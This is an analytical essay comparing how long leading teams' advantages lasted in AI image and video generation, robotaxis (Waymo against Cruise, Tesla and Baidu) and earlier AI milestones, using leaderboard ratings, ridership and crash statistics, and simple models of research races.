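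OpenAI had fallen behind on photorealistic images by January 2025. In *IMAGINE-E* (2025), human raters gave DALL·E 3 the lowest score of six models, 5.90, against 8.68 for Midjourney and 9.38 for FLUX.1. Some of Stable Diffusion's inventors had founded Black Forest Labs, the company that made FLUX.1.

### What rivals could get for free

Researchers at the University of Munich and the start-up Runway had published Stable Diffusion's method in December 2021, four months before DALL·E 2. Their program compresses each picture before the diffusion starts. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers, and the compressed version has 16,384, or 48 times fewer. The network therefore needs much less computation, so people could run Stable Diffusion on a good gaming PC.

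The training data was also public. A volunteer group called LAION had published a list of nearly six billion web images with captions. To remove captions that didn't fit, the volunteers used CLIP, a model OpenAI had released in 2021 that measures how well a text matches a picture. OpenAI kept DALL·E 2's parameters private, but Stable Diffusion also relied on part of CLIP to process its users' prompts.

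Training took about 150,000 GPU-hours (about 17 GPU-years) and cost roughly $600,000 at market prices. That was less than a quarter of the GPU time Facebook used for ELF OpenGo, although the chips were newer. Drug companies had confidential protein structures, so they could use OpenFold3 to build something outsiders couldn't copy. No company had a comparable advantage in images, because anyone could collect captioned pictures from the web.

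### Sora, ten months before its release

OpenAI presented Sora on 15 February 2024 with clips of up to a minute, far longer and more coherent than those of existing products. Only safety testers and a few artists and film-makers could use it. OpenAI withheld the technical details, as DeepMind had at first with AlphaFold 2, but said that Sora was a diffusion model built on a transformer. William Peebles, one of Sora's leaders, had co-written a public paper on that design in 2022.

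Competitors released their video generators to the public first. The Chinese video company Kuaishou launched Kling on 6 June, though at first users needed a Chinese phone number. The American start-up Luma opened Dream Machine to everyone on 12 June, and Runway opened Gen-3 Alpha to subscribers a few weeks later. Their clips lasted only five or ten seconds. OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT users on 9 December, in a faster version limited to 20-second clips.

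Until then, nobody outside OpenAI could measure how good Sora was. OpenAI had picked the clips it showed, and a model that produces one excellent clip in fifty attempts can look the same in a demonstration as one that does so every time. In October 2024, Meta compared its unreleased Movie Gen model with Sora's published clips, and its raters slightly preferred Movie Gen. Movie Gen's margin over Kling 1.5, which Kuaishou had released in September, was even smaller. This suggests Kling had roughly caught up with Sora, although Meta had to use different prompts for the two comparisons.

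| | DALL·E 2 | Sora |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first demonstration | 6 April 2022 | 15 February 2024 |
| First rival result of similar quality | Imagen, 47 days later | Kling 1.5, about 7 months later |
| First rival product of similar quality | Stable Diffusion, 4½ months later, if it was good enough | Kling 1.5, about 7 months later |
| OpenAI's own product open to the public | Nearly 6 months later | Nearly 10 months later |

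OpenAI's lead in demonstrations lasted under seven weeks in images and about seven months in video. It probably never led in products, because the public could already use a rival of similar quality when each of its systems became generally available. Even if Sora was still ahead of Kling that December, OpenAI's lead soon ended. On 16 December, a week after OpenAI released Sora, Google announced Veo 2, which Google's raters preferred to the released version of Sora.

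OpenAI's leads in image and video generation were short compared with those in Go or protein structure. They fit Christiano's argument about investment, since Google, Meta, Kuaishou and several start-ups all wanted to sell the same thing. They are harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view, because rivals matched the first result within a year both times. The release dates also reflect caution and the cost of running the models, so they don't show how quickly OpenAI could have launched a product.

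### How blind votes become ratings

A prompt such as "a cat riding a bicycle in the rain" has no single correct result, so the main leaderboards rank models by which results people prefer. *Image Generators in the Arena* describes how the testing company Artificial Analysis does this. The company picks two models at random, gives both the same prompt and shows people the results without naming the models. It treats each vote as the result of a game and converts the votes from all pairings into Elo ratings. If one model wins 640 of 1,000 votes against another, the formula puts it 100 points ahead.

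Midjourney v6 led more than a dozen other models when Artificial Analysis introduced its image leaderboard in 2024.

The votes replace automatic measures that can be badly wrong. One of these, CLIPScore, put FLUX.1 last of the six models in *IMAGINE-E*, while people put it first. But votes have problems of their own:

- They measure taste. A voter may choose the prettier picture over the one that follows the instructions. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023) avoids this by asking people separate questions about realism, beauty, originality and match with the description.
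- The numbers depend on the pool of models. Artificial Analysis lists ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 pro at exactly 1,000 with no margin of error, so it evidently serves as the fixed point of the scale. Another site may give the same model a very different score.
- Small gaps mean little. In January 2026 the two top video models on the site Arena, formerly LMArena, had error ranges wide enough for either to be anywhere from first to fifth.

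Voters also disagree more as the best models get closer in quality. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes a test by Everypixel with 13 production professionals. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 ranked above real photographs overall but had no statistically clear advantage when the professionals compared the two directly. Everypixel sells image generation, but it had little reason to invent this mixed result.

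### The contest for first place in video

In May 2025, Google released Veo 3, which generated video with matching speech and sound. OpenAI added both four months later with Sora 2. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) compares the original Sora to GPT-1, the company's first and very limited language model. After Sora 2's release, OpenAI's and Google's text-to-video models had close scores on Arena.

| Date | Best score | OpenAI's best score |
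|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Google, 1,383 | 1,356 |
| 27 January 2026 | Google and OpenAI, 1,370 | 1,370 |
| 6 March 2026 | Google, 1,381 | 1,367 |
| 12 May 2026 | ByteDance, 1,457 | 1,368 |

The December figures come from LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025), and the rest come from later editions by Arena (2026). Before May, the gap between Google and OpenAI was never more than 27 points, which means the leader would be expected to win at most about 54% of the votes between the two.

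ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, then took the lead. Its best model was 126 points behind Google's in Arena's March ranking and 85 points ahead in the 12 May ranking, less than ten weeks later. An 85-point lead corresponds to about 62% of the votes between two models. Alibaba was second in May, 22 points behind ByteDance.

The March ranking also puts an upper limit on how long the original Sora stayed ahead of downloadable models. OpenAI's lowest entry, presumably that first Sora, scored 1,071 points. Several openly licensed models scored higher, the best being Kandinsky with 1,179. Open developers therefore took at most 25 months to match the first Sora, and probably much less, since some of their models were already months old.

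### What happened to Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for the API that let other companies build on Sora.

Computing power and money explain the decision to discontinue Sora better than poor quality does, since Sora had been level with Google's best model only two months before the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a lot of computing power while OpenAI was short of it and wanted to concentrate on business products. *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months* reports that monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, and that the app earned only about $2.1 million from purchases in total.

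The same article said that Sora 2 was still available to paying ChatGPT users. But *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also dropped its plans for video in ChatGPT, and OpenAI now directs former Sora users to ChatGPT only for images. A $1 billion deal with Disney also ended. Disney described OpenAI's decision as an exit from video generation in a statement to the Associated Press (*OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora*, 2026).

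The Sora researchers stayed at OpenAI. A company spokesperson told Engadget (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026) that they would work on simulating the physical world to help train robots. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* later reported that the company planned to bring the model back. OpenAI's absence from the market therefore doesn't show that it could no longer build a competitive video model.

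### The standings in 2026

A mid-2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* has two Chinese models tied for first.

| Model | Company | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | 1,211 |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | Alibaba | 1,211 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Kuaishou | 1,099 |
| Veo 3.1 | Google | 1,094 |
| Sora 2 | OpenAI | 1,080 |
| LTX-2.3 Fast, the best downloadable model | Lightricks | 976 |

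On the company's leaderboard for silent video, HappyHorse led Seedance by 84 points, so the two were tied only when voters could hear the sound.

The order kept changing. ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 in July, according to *三条路线、一个赛点，谁能在AI视频的万亿牌局中笑到最后？* (王, 2026), a survey of the Chinese video companies. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 entered the top three for video in early September, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the technology site IT之家's weekly summary of Arena's rankings. By mid-November IT之家 had Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 in sixth and seventh place and Wan 3.0 in eighth, although the same article's headline put Chinese models in the top five.

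Downloadable video models may have caught up even faster. The best one was 235 points behind the leaders in the mid-2026 table. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) reports that by November at least one was in the top three of a ranking based on Artificial Analysis's ratings. The article summarizes the ratings second-hand, so the exact position is uncertain.

Customers can also switch easily. Creative Bloq's *So, what are the best AI video generators* points out that Adobe's Firefly offers Veo, Kling, Runway and Luma's model in one product. Firefly users can therefore leave a company that falls behind without learning a new program.

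OpenAI regained first place in image generation. It released GPT Image 2 on 21 April 2026, and takoekino.pro's *GPT Image 2 от OpenAI против Nano Banana 2 от Google* (2026) reported that it started 242 points ahead of every other model, which would mean winning about 80% of votes. The lead looks smaller on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) gives GPT Image 2 a rating of 1,339 there as of September and calls its lead over second place the largest recorded on that leaderboard. But Google's Nano Banana 2 was fifth with 1,254, so the gap to second place was at most 85 points.

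On 11 September OpenAI's next model, GPT Images 2.5, took the top two places on Artificial Analysis's image leaderboard (24/7 Wall St., *GPT Images 2.5 tops the image quality charts*, 2026). By then OpenAI had led in images for about five months, longer than Google had taken to match DALL·E 2. In late November ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered Arena's image ranking in 11th place with 1,296 points, which IT之家 said was the best position of any Chinese model.

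## Robotaxis: why Waymo's lead has lasted

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has run the largest American robotaxi (self-driving taxi) service for years, even though General Motors (GM), Amazon and Tesla spent heavily to compete with it. This is the strongest evidence that a large lead can last while competitors are trying to close it. A robotaxi service is useful only in cities where the company already has cars. By contrast, people can switch image generators in a minute, which is partly why OpenAI's early lead in image generation was so short.

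### From a Google project to half a million rides a week

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. These dates come from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers.

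| Date | Waymo rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| December 2025 | 450,000 |
| Spring 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | Over 500,000 |

The table combines figures from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, Oh (2026) and the research firm Sacra. Ridership grew fivefold a year until spring 2025, then slowed. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) projected a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In early November 2026, the company reported only "more than 500,000", from about 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities.

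Companies also report their rides to California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. If the national total is a little over 500,000 a week, roughly 70% of Waymo's rides are in California.

### How far behind the rivals are

| Company | Is a human driver or monitor in the car? | Latest figures |
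|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No | Over 500,000 rides a week; 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026 |
| Tesla | No in Austin and Dallas; yes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Nearly 2 million driverless miles by September 2026 |
| Zoox (Amazon) | No | Operates in Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami; no published mileage |
| Apollo Go (Baidu) | No | Over 250,000 rides a week in October 2025 |

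Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car and removed the monitors in January 2026. According to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*, people still drive the service's cars in the Bay Area because Tesla lacks the permits for driverless rides. When Tesla announced the San Antonio service in late 2026, it didn't say whether those cars would have monitors.

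Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, so it drives Tesla's driverless total in about four days. Waymo had driven more than seven million miles without a driver by late 2023, which puts Tesla about three years behind.

Tesla leads on one measure, the number of vehicles registered for driverless operation in Texas. On 17 November it had 1,507 and Waymo had 1,321, the Tesla-focused site Teslarati reported in *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). But a registered car may not be in use, and registrations don't show how many rides either company provides.

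Rivals matched Waymo's first result in about two years but took much longer to approach its current scale. GM's subsidiary Cruise launched a commercial service in San Francisco in 2022, and Baidu began charging for driverless rides in two Chinese cities that August. Cruise then collapsed, and no American company has come close to the size of Waymo's service.

### Whether the lead is worldwide

Baidu said its driverless rides passed 250,000 a week in October 2025, a level Waymo had reached that April. On that measure, Waymo's worldwide lead was about six months. The figure is Baidu's own and more than a year old, so it can't show who is ahead now.

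The two companies also don't compete for the same passengers. Apollo Go operates mainly in China, and American rules will ban Chinese self-driving software from new cars starting with the 2027 model year. These rules protect some of Waymo's lead in the United States.

Waymo's long lead is in the United States, and other Chinese companies have moved into markets it hasn't entered. WeRide and Uber began commercial driverless rides in Abu Dhabi in November 2025, and Pony.ai plans a European service with Uber, according to Noqta (2026). Waymo planned to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028, but El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) noted in October that the company still had to prove itself outside the United States.

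### What ended Cruise

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise then took its whole fleet off the road, and it was still using human safety drivers the following summer, as Fortune (2024) reported. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

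Cruise's software may also have been worse than Waymo's. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) found that Cruise had more crashes per mile in San Francisco, though their data covered only about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. A software error worsened the pedestrian's injuries, but Cruise's dealings with the regulator helped turn one accident into a shutdown. Cruise might have recovered if its owner had been more patient.

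### How safe Waymo's cars are

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. It counts its own crashes using reports it must file with the federal government, and calculates the human rate from police records and mileage in the same counties. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because drivers don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police.

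| Evidence | Who did the analysis | Driverless miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All injury crashes | Waymo | 271.3 million | 82% | About 79–85% |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | Waymo | 271.3 million | 95% | About 85–99% |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | Waymo | 56.7 million | 96% | 87–99% |
| Crashes serious enough to report to the police | IIHS | About 50 million | 68% | About 59–75% |

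*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, reports the intersection result. The intervals marked "about" are rough calculations from crash counts. Human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had about three. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8. Since 8.8 is 15% of 58 and 0.6 is 1%, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. This range treats the human rate as exact and allows only for chance, so the true reduction could fall outside it if the comparison is biased.

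Waymo's injury rate is well below that of human drivers even without the adjustment for unreported crashes. Removing the adjustment would lower the human rate from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, compared with Waymo's 0.67, so the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

IIHS provides the best independent check. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read descriptions of self-driving crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 81% fewer injury crashes for Waymo, almost the same as the company's own figure. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and Waymo did slightly worse than humans in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. No other company in the study published its driverless miles, so IIHS couldn't calculate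 their crash rates.

The comparison with all human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo partly addressed this by adding a comparison with drivers of newer cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for the newer-car group. Sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter benchmark, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

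Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%. This helps answer another objection, that Waymo's injury rate is low partly because its taxis are often empty. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, but airbags can deploy in an empty car.

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to make a separate claim about deaths. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' objection that the cars stay on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The published comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways, where Waymo has had some of its most serious trouble.

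### School buses, floods and freeways

In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because some had passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. In May 2026 it suspended service in parts of Georgia and Texas after cars drove into flooded streets. It also paused freeway rides that month, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars that might fail to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

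Waymo returned to freeways in July. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes how three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 on 5 November, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere but kept operating on other streets.

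Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still handle freeway construction zones badly. The November incidents happened after Waymo had tried to fix the problem, so it evidently hasn't solved everything its rivals are still working on.

Tesla has had regulatory trouble too. Federal investigators opened an inquiry into its two-seat Cybercab one day after the car launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

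### Why a safety record takes so long to build

Serious crashes are rare, so a company needs a lot of driving to show that its cars have fewer of them. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) made this point when Waymo could analyse only 6.1 million miles of self-driving with trained operators.

In Waymo's cities, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. A car that was exactly as safe would average 0.42 such crashes in two million miles, roughly the distance Tesla had covered without monitors by September 2026. The chance of having none is

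e^(−0.42) ≈ 0.66

So even a perfect record over two million miles would be weak evidence, because an ordinary human driver would match it about two times in three. To bring that chance below 5%, a company must have no crashes over a distance in which human drivers would average three. At the human rate of 0.21 crashes per million miles, that distance is about 14 million miles, which Waymo drives in under four weeks.

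A rival can buy more cars, but putting thousands of unproven ones on the road is dangerous. It therefore has to build up mileage gradually, and one bad accident can stop it, as happened to Cruise. Fourteen million miles is a modest distance for a large fleet, so the need to build up mileage can explain a delay of a year or two better than a permanent lead.

### Permits, depots and patient money

A safety record also matters more in some states than in others. Tesla lacks the permits to offer driverless rides in California, where Waymo provides most of its rides. In Texas, Tesla has a slightly larger registered fleet than Waymo. This suggests that permits protect Waymo, although Tesla's failure to get them may partly reflect the quality of its system.

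To enter a new city, Waymo first sends human drivers to map the streets, then tests the cars with specialists on board. It also needs somewhere to charge, clean and repair them. A software company can reach millions of customers without doing any of this. The work favours a company that started early, but a rival with enough money can do it too.

Few owners would have funded Waymo for this long. Waymo raised $16 billion in early 2026, and Alphabet supplied a reported $13 billion of that, according to Claims Journal (2026). Sacra estimated Waymo's revenue at $355 million a year that February, so the round was about 45 times annual revenue. It was more than GM had spent on Cruise in total. Amazon could afford to fund Zoox for just as long, so funding alone doesn't explain why Waymo leads.

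### Tesla's bet on cameras

Waymo's cars use lasers and radar as well as cameras, and its service depends on detailed maps. Tesla relies on cameras, which are cheap and already installed in the millions of cars it has sold. Those cars can record unusual situations for training. If Tesla can train a network to drive safely from video alone, it could create a very large robotaxi fleet almost at once through a software update, without mapping each city first.

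Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has been predicting robotaxis for years, and in 2019 he expected more than a million Teslas to be operating as robotaxis in 2020. In October 2026 the company said that customers' cars might be able to drive without supervision in the second quarter of 2027, and only in the areas its own robotaxis already serve. According to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, cars with an older Tesla computer, HW3, can't support unsupervised driving at all. The argument for Tesla depends on its large existing fleet, which includes those cars.

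So far, Tesla's service looks more like Waymo's than Musk's forecast implied. It covers parts of selected cities and mostly avoids highways. According to Tesla's data, its robotaxis drove fewer miles with paying passengers in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first.

Still, Tesla's total driverless mileage is growing quickly. It rose from 380,000 in late July to over a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), and to nearly two million by the end of that month. Tesla was then driving almost a million miles a month, compared with about 17 million for Waymo. If Waymo's monthly mileage stayed flat, Tesla's would have to double just over four more times to match it. Tesla also sells the Cybercab for $29,990, so it may be able to expand cheaply if the system proves safe. The forecast was wrong about timing, but the argument behind it could still prove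 right.

### Which of these barriers are about AI

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's software and trained parameters, and scientists could use them almost immediately. If Waymo released its driving software and trained parameters, a taxi company would still need maps, depots, permits, its own safety record and cars with compatible sensors. In most American cities, it would probably take the company years to match Waymo's service.

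Software still matters, because a system that was much better at handling unfamiliar streets would need less mapping, and one that reliably recognised construction zones would not have lost access to California's freeways. Tesla's camera-based design also depends on AI, since the software has to make up for the missing lasers and radar. But the company with the best driving software would not necessarily provide the most rides, and nobody outside these companies can compare their software directly.

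Christiano's argument from investment implies that a narrow problem with this much money behind it should produce only a small lead. Cruise and Baidu took roughly two years to match Waymo's first result, which is longer than the argument suggests, but not enormously so. Waymo's much longer lead in American ridership is harder to reconcile with his argument. He could fairly reply that much of this lead comes from running a taxi company, and that the lead would be much shorter in a product customers can download.

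## Do few rivals and selective memory explain the large leads?

Waymo is unusual in having kept a long lead over rich rivals. Most of the other teams with long leads had few serious rivals, and people may remember those leads only because they were long. If both points are right, the famous leads are much weaker evidence of what a single team can do. The table lists the earlier cases by date.

| Leader's first result | Serious rivals at the time | Method published? | Catch-up time | Contested? |
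|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, chess, 1997 | None with similar hardware | Partly | At most 5½ or 9½ years, depending on the test | Hardly |
| Watson, *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | None known | Yes | Unknown | No |
| AlphaGo, January 2016 | None clear | Yes | At most 21–27 months | Only later |
| DeepStack, poker, December 2016 | Carnegie Mellon | Yes | 7 weeks | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero (three-day version), October 2017 | Facebook, Tencent | Yes | At most 16 months | Yes |
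| AlphaZero, chess, December 2017 | Several chess projects | Yes | Probably 12–17 months | Yes |
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II, January 2019 | None clear | After nine months | At most 23 months, on weak evidence | Hardly |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2, April 2019 | None known | Yes | No known match | No |
| Waymo, public driverless rides, 2020 | Cruise, Baidu, Amazon, Tesla | No | About 2 years | Yes |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | Dozens of academic groups; Tencent and Baidu also entered | After 7½ months | At most 24 months | Yes, until DeepMind released it |
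| DALL·E 2, April 2022 | Google and others | Yes | 47 days | Yes |
| Sora, February 2024 | Kuaishou, Runway, Meta, Google | Outline only | About 7 months | Yes |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Baidu, ByteDance, start-ups | Yes, at first without code | About 4 months | Yes |
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | OpenAI and others, through general models | Outline only | Just under 12 months | Yes, indirectly |
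| IsoDDE, February 2026 | Several companies | No | No public match after 9 months | Probably |

Nine of these leads were contested from the start and have ended. They lasted between 47 days and about two years, with a median of just under a year. Five leads were uncontested, contested late, or barely contested. The shortest catch-up time among these was 21 months, and two have no date of parity. Christiano's argument from investment predicts this pattern.

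Whether the leader published its method is less closely related to how long its lead lasted. Kuaishou matched Sora in about seven months without OpenAI's method, while Facebook, which had DeepMind's papers, may have needed 16 months to match AlphaGo Zero.

The last column is also partly a product of hindsight. A rival that tries to catch up and fails may never mention it, so a long lead can look uncontested when it wasn't. Experimental biology has many such hidden rivals. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) identified 1,611 races in which separate teams were solving the same or a very similar protein structure in the laboratory. Most of the losing teams learned only near the end that they had a competitor. These races could be identified because scientists have to deposit a structure in the Protein Data Bank before they publish it, but AI has no such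 archive of unpublished attempts.

### How the number of rivals affects the gap

A simple model shows how much difference rivals can make. Suppose *n* equally good teams are working on a problem, and each has a constant chance of success per year, so that any one of them would take *T* years on average. When the first team succeeds, *n* − 1 teams remain. Their combined chance of success is (*n* − 1)/*T* per year, so the average wait for the next one is

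expected gap = T / (n − 1)

If *T* is six years, the results are:

| Teams | Expected time to first success | Expected gap to the second | Chance of a gap over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 years | 6 years | 72% |
| 4 | 1.5 years | 2 years | 37% |
| 11 | 0.55 years | 0.6 years | 4% |

The teams in this model are equally good, but when there are only two, the winner leads by an average of six years. Observers would probably credit that lead to the winner's brilliance. Even with four teams, a lead of more than two years is fairly common.

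### Where the model goes wrong

Economists have long used the same assumption of a constant chance in models of research races. Doraszelski (2003) points out that its main weakness is that what a team has already learned doesn't affect its current chance of success, so a team that has worked for five years is no closer to success than one that has just started.

If past work brings a team closer to finishing, teams that start together tend to finish closer together. Suppose the six years consist of three consecutive stages, each taking two years on average. When the first of two teams finishes, the other has usually completed a stage or two, so the expected gap is 3.75 years instead of 6.

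Publication shortens the gap further, because it helps only the teams that haven't finished. If the winner's paper cuts each remaining team's average time from six years to one, the expected gap with four teams falls from two years to four months. Even without a paper, rivals learn that the problem is solvable, which makes it easier for them to raise money.

Tools that teams share before anyone has won can shorten the winner's lead. Suppose all four teams spend five years waiting for something they all need, such as faster chips, and each then takes an average of one more year. The expected gap is again four months, even though the average total is still six years. Shared methods probably contributed in the same way to the close finish in poker.

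Differences in ability between teams increase the expected lead. Suppose one team would take two years on average and three others twelve years each. The strong team finishes first two-thirds of the time, and when it does, its expected lead is four years. Averaged over all possible winners, the expected lead is about 3.2 years, compared with 1.8 for four equal teams with the same combined chance of success.

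A lead can also drive rivals away. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* argues that a firm that has fallen behind will stop competing unless it can jump ahead, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. The lack of rivals may therefore be a result of a long lead rather than its cause.

Something like this almost happened in protein structure prediction. AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that DeepMind's entry had made him reconsider whether to stay in the field, and that nearly every academic he had spoken to shared the concern. But most of the field evidently stayed, and AlQuraishi later helped rebuild AlphaFold 2.

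One reason to stay in a race is that finishing second still has value. In the races Hill and Stein studied, the losing team's paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner's. The structural biologists they surveyed guessed 59% on average. Rivals may therefore give up on a race that would still have been worth finishing, because they overestimate the penalty for losing.

The number of rivals also depends on the problem. In Hill and Stein's model in *Race to the Bottom*, scientists choose which projects to enter, and the most promising projects attract the most entrants. Go and image generation therefore differed in more than the number of teams. If many companies enter a field just when the necessary tools become available, they will finish close together partly because they all started at the right time. So the table can't show how long AlphaGo's lead would have lasted if DeepMind had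 faced five rich competitors.

### Leads that nobody tried to close

The SS *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that nobody built a larger one for about forty years. But the ship ran at a loss for years and never filled its holds, so other shipowners had little reason to want one, and the forty-year gap is poor evidence of how hard it was to build a bigger ship.

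OpenAI Five's lead in Dota 2 has the same problem. Statisticians call an observation like this censored, meaning it ended before the event of interest could happen. If someone switches off a bulb after 100 hours in a study of how long light bulbs last, the study shows only that the bulb lasts at least 100 hours, and leaving it off for another year adds no information. Similarly, once rivals stop trying, the further length of a lead is not evidence of how hard it is to catch up.

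Suppose that five leads have these histories:

| Lead | Years it has stood | Years in which serious rivals tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | A rival caught up |
| B | 2 | 2 | A rival caught up |
| C | 3 | 3 | A rival caught up |
| D | 8 | 2 | The rivals gave up |
| E | 8 | 0 | Nobody tried |

Averaging the years each lead has stood gives 4.4 years, but this counts 14 years in which nobody was competing. Leaving out D and E gives an average of two years, but this ignores the two years of failed attempts on D. If the chance of catching up is constant, the best estimate divides all the years of trying by the number of successes:

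(1 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 0) / 3 ≈ 2.7 years

Lead E contributes nothing, and would still contribute nothing if it stood for a century.

The same calculation works for the real cases. The nine contested leads that have ended add up to about 104 months, treating upper limits as actual lengths and using the midpoint of AlphaZero's range. IsoDDE adds nine months without a public match, bringing the total to about 113 months for nine catch-ups, or a little over a year each. OpenAI Five adds nothing to this total, although nobody is known to have matched it in more than seven years.

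This estimate could be too high or too low. Several of the figures are upper limits, so rivals may have caught up sooner. But rivals are most likely to give up on the hardest problems. If they would have needed ten more years to close lead D, 2.7 years is far too low, and the formula can't correct for that.

### Why people remember the longest leads

Long leads are also easier to remember than short ones. Suppose there are ten domains, and in each the gap between the first and second team comes from the same distribution, with a mean of one year and a constant chance of closing. If all ten gaps start together, the first closes after a tenth of a year on average. Nine are left, so the next closes a ninth of a year later, and so on until only one is left, which takes another year. The longest gap therefore has an expected length of

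1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9 years

The median gap is about eight months. Someone who remembers only the longest gap will think the typical lead is about four times as long as it is. With a hundred domains, the longest gap would average about 5.2 years, even if the individual domains were no different.

The nine contested leads are compatible with this model. If they all came from a distribution with a mean of one year, the longest would average about 2.8 years, and the longest in the table is about two, so special ability isn't needed to explain the spread. But the sample is small and wasn't random, so it can't rule out a distribution in which a few leads last for decades.

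Close finishes are easy to forget. Hill and Stein report that in spring 2013, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University deposited nearly identical structures of the same enzyme complex one week apart. Leiden had collected its data seven months before Irvine, but Irvine published first, in *Science*, and Leiden's paper appeared in a less prominent journal. Few people outside structural biology have heard of either team.

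Publicity also affects which results people remember. AlQuraishi notes in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that academic groups had made about as much progress between the two previous contests as DeepMind's first AlphaFold did in 2018, and from a lower starting point. The earlier advance made few if any headlines. Anyone who followed the field only through the news would have missed about half of its recent progress and overestimated DeepMind's share.

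Selective memory can't explain why any particular lead was large. DeepMind was about 800 rating points ahead in Go, whether or not anybody remembers the close contests. Selective memory does affect how often we should expect similar leads in the future.

### How common large jumps are

Measuring how common large leads are would require a dataset like the one Hanson asked for. The nearest substitute is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated substantially in 2020. It covers 38 measures of technological progress, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

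AI Impacts found ten events that clearly broke an earlier trend by more than a century's worth of progress. About 32% of the measures it examined had at least one such break, but only about 1.4% of new data points were breaks that large. AI Impacts had picked measures that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these figures as rough upper limits for technology in general. It examined two AI measures, the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rates in the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won in 2012. Neither jumped ahead by even ten years' worth of progress, though the contest had only two earlier years of data.

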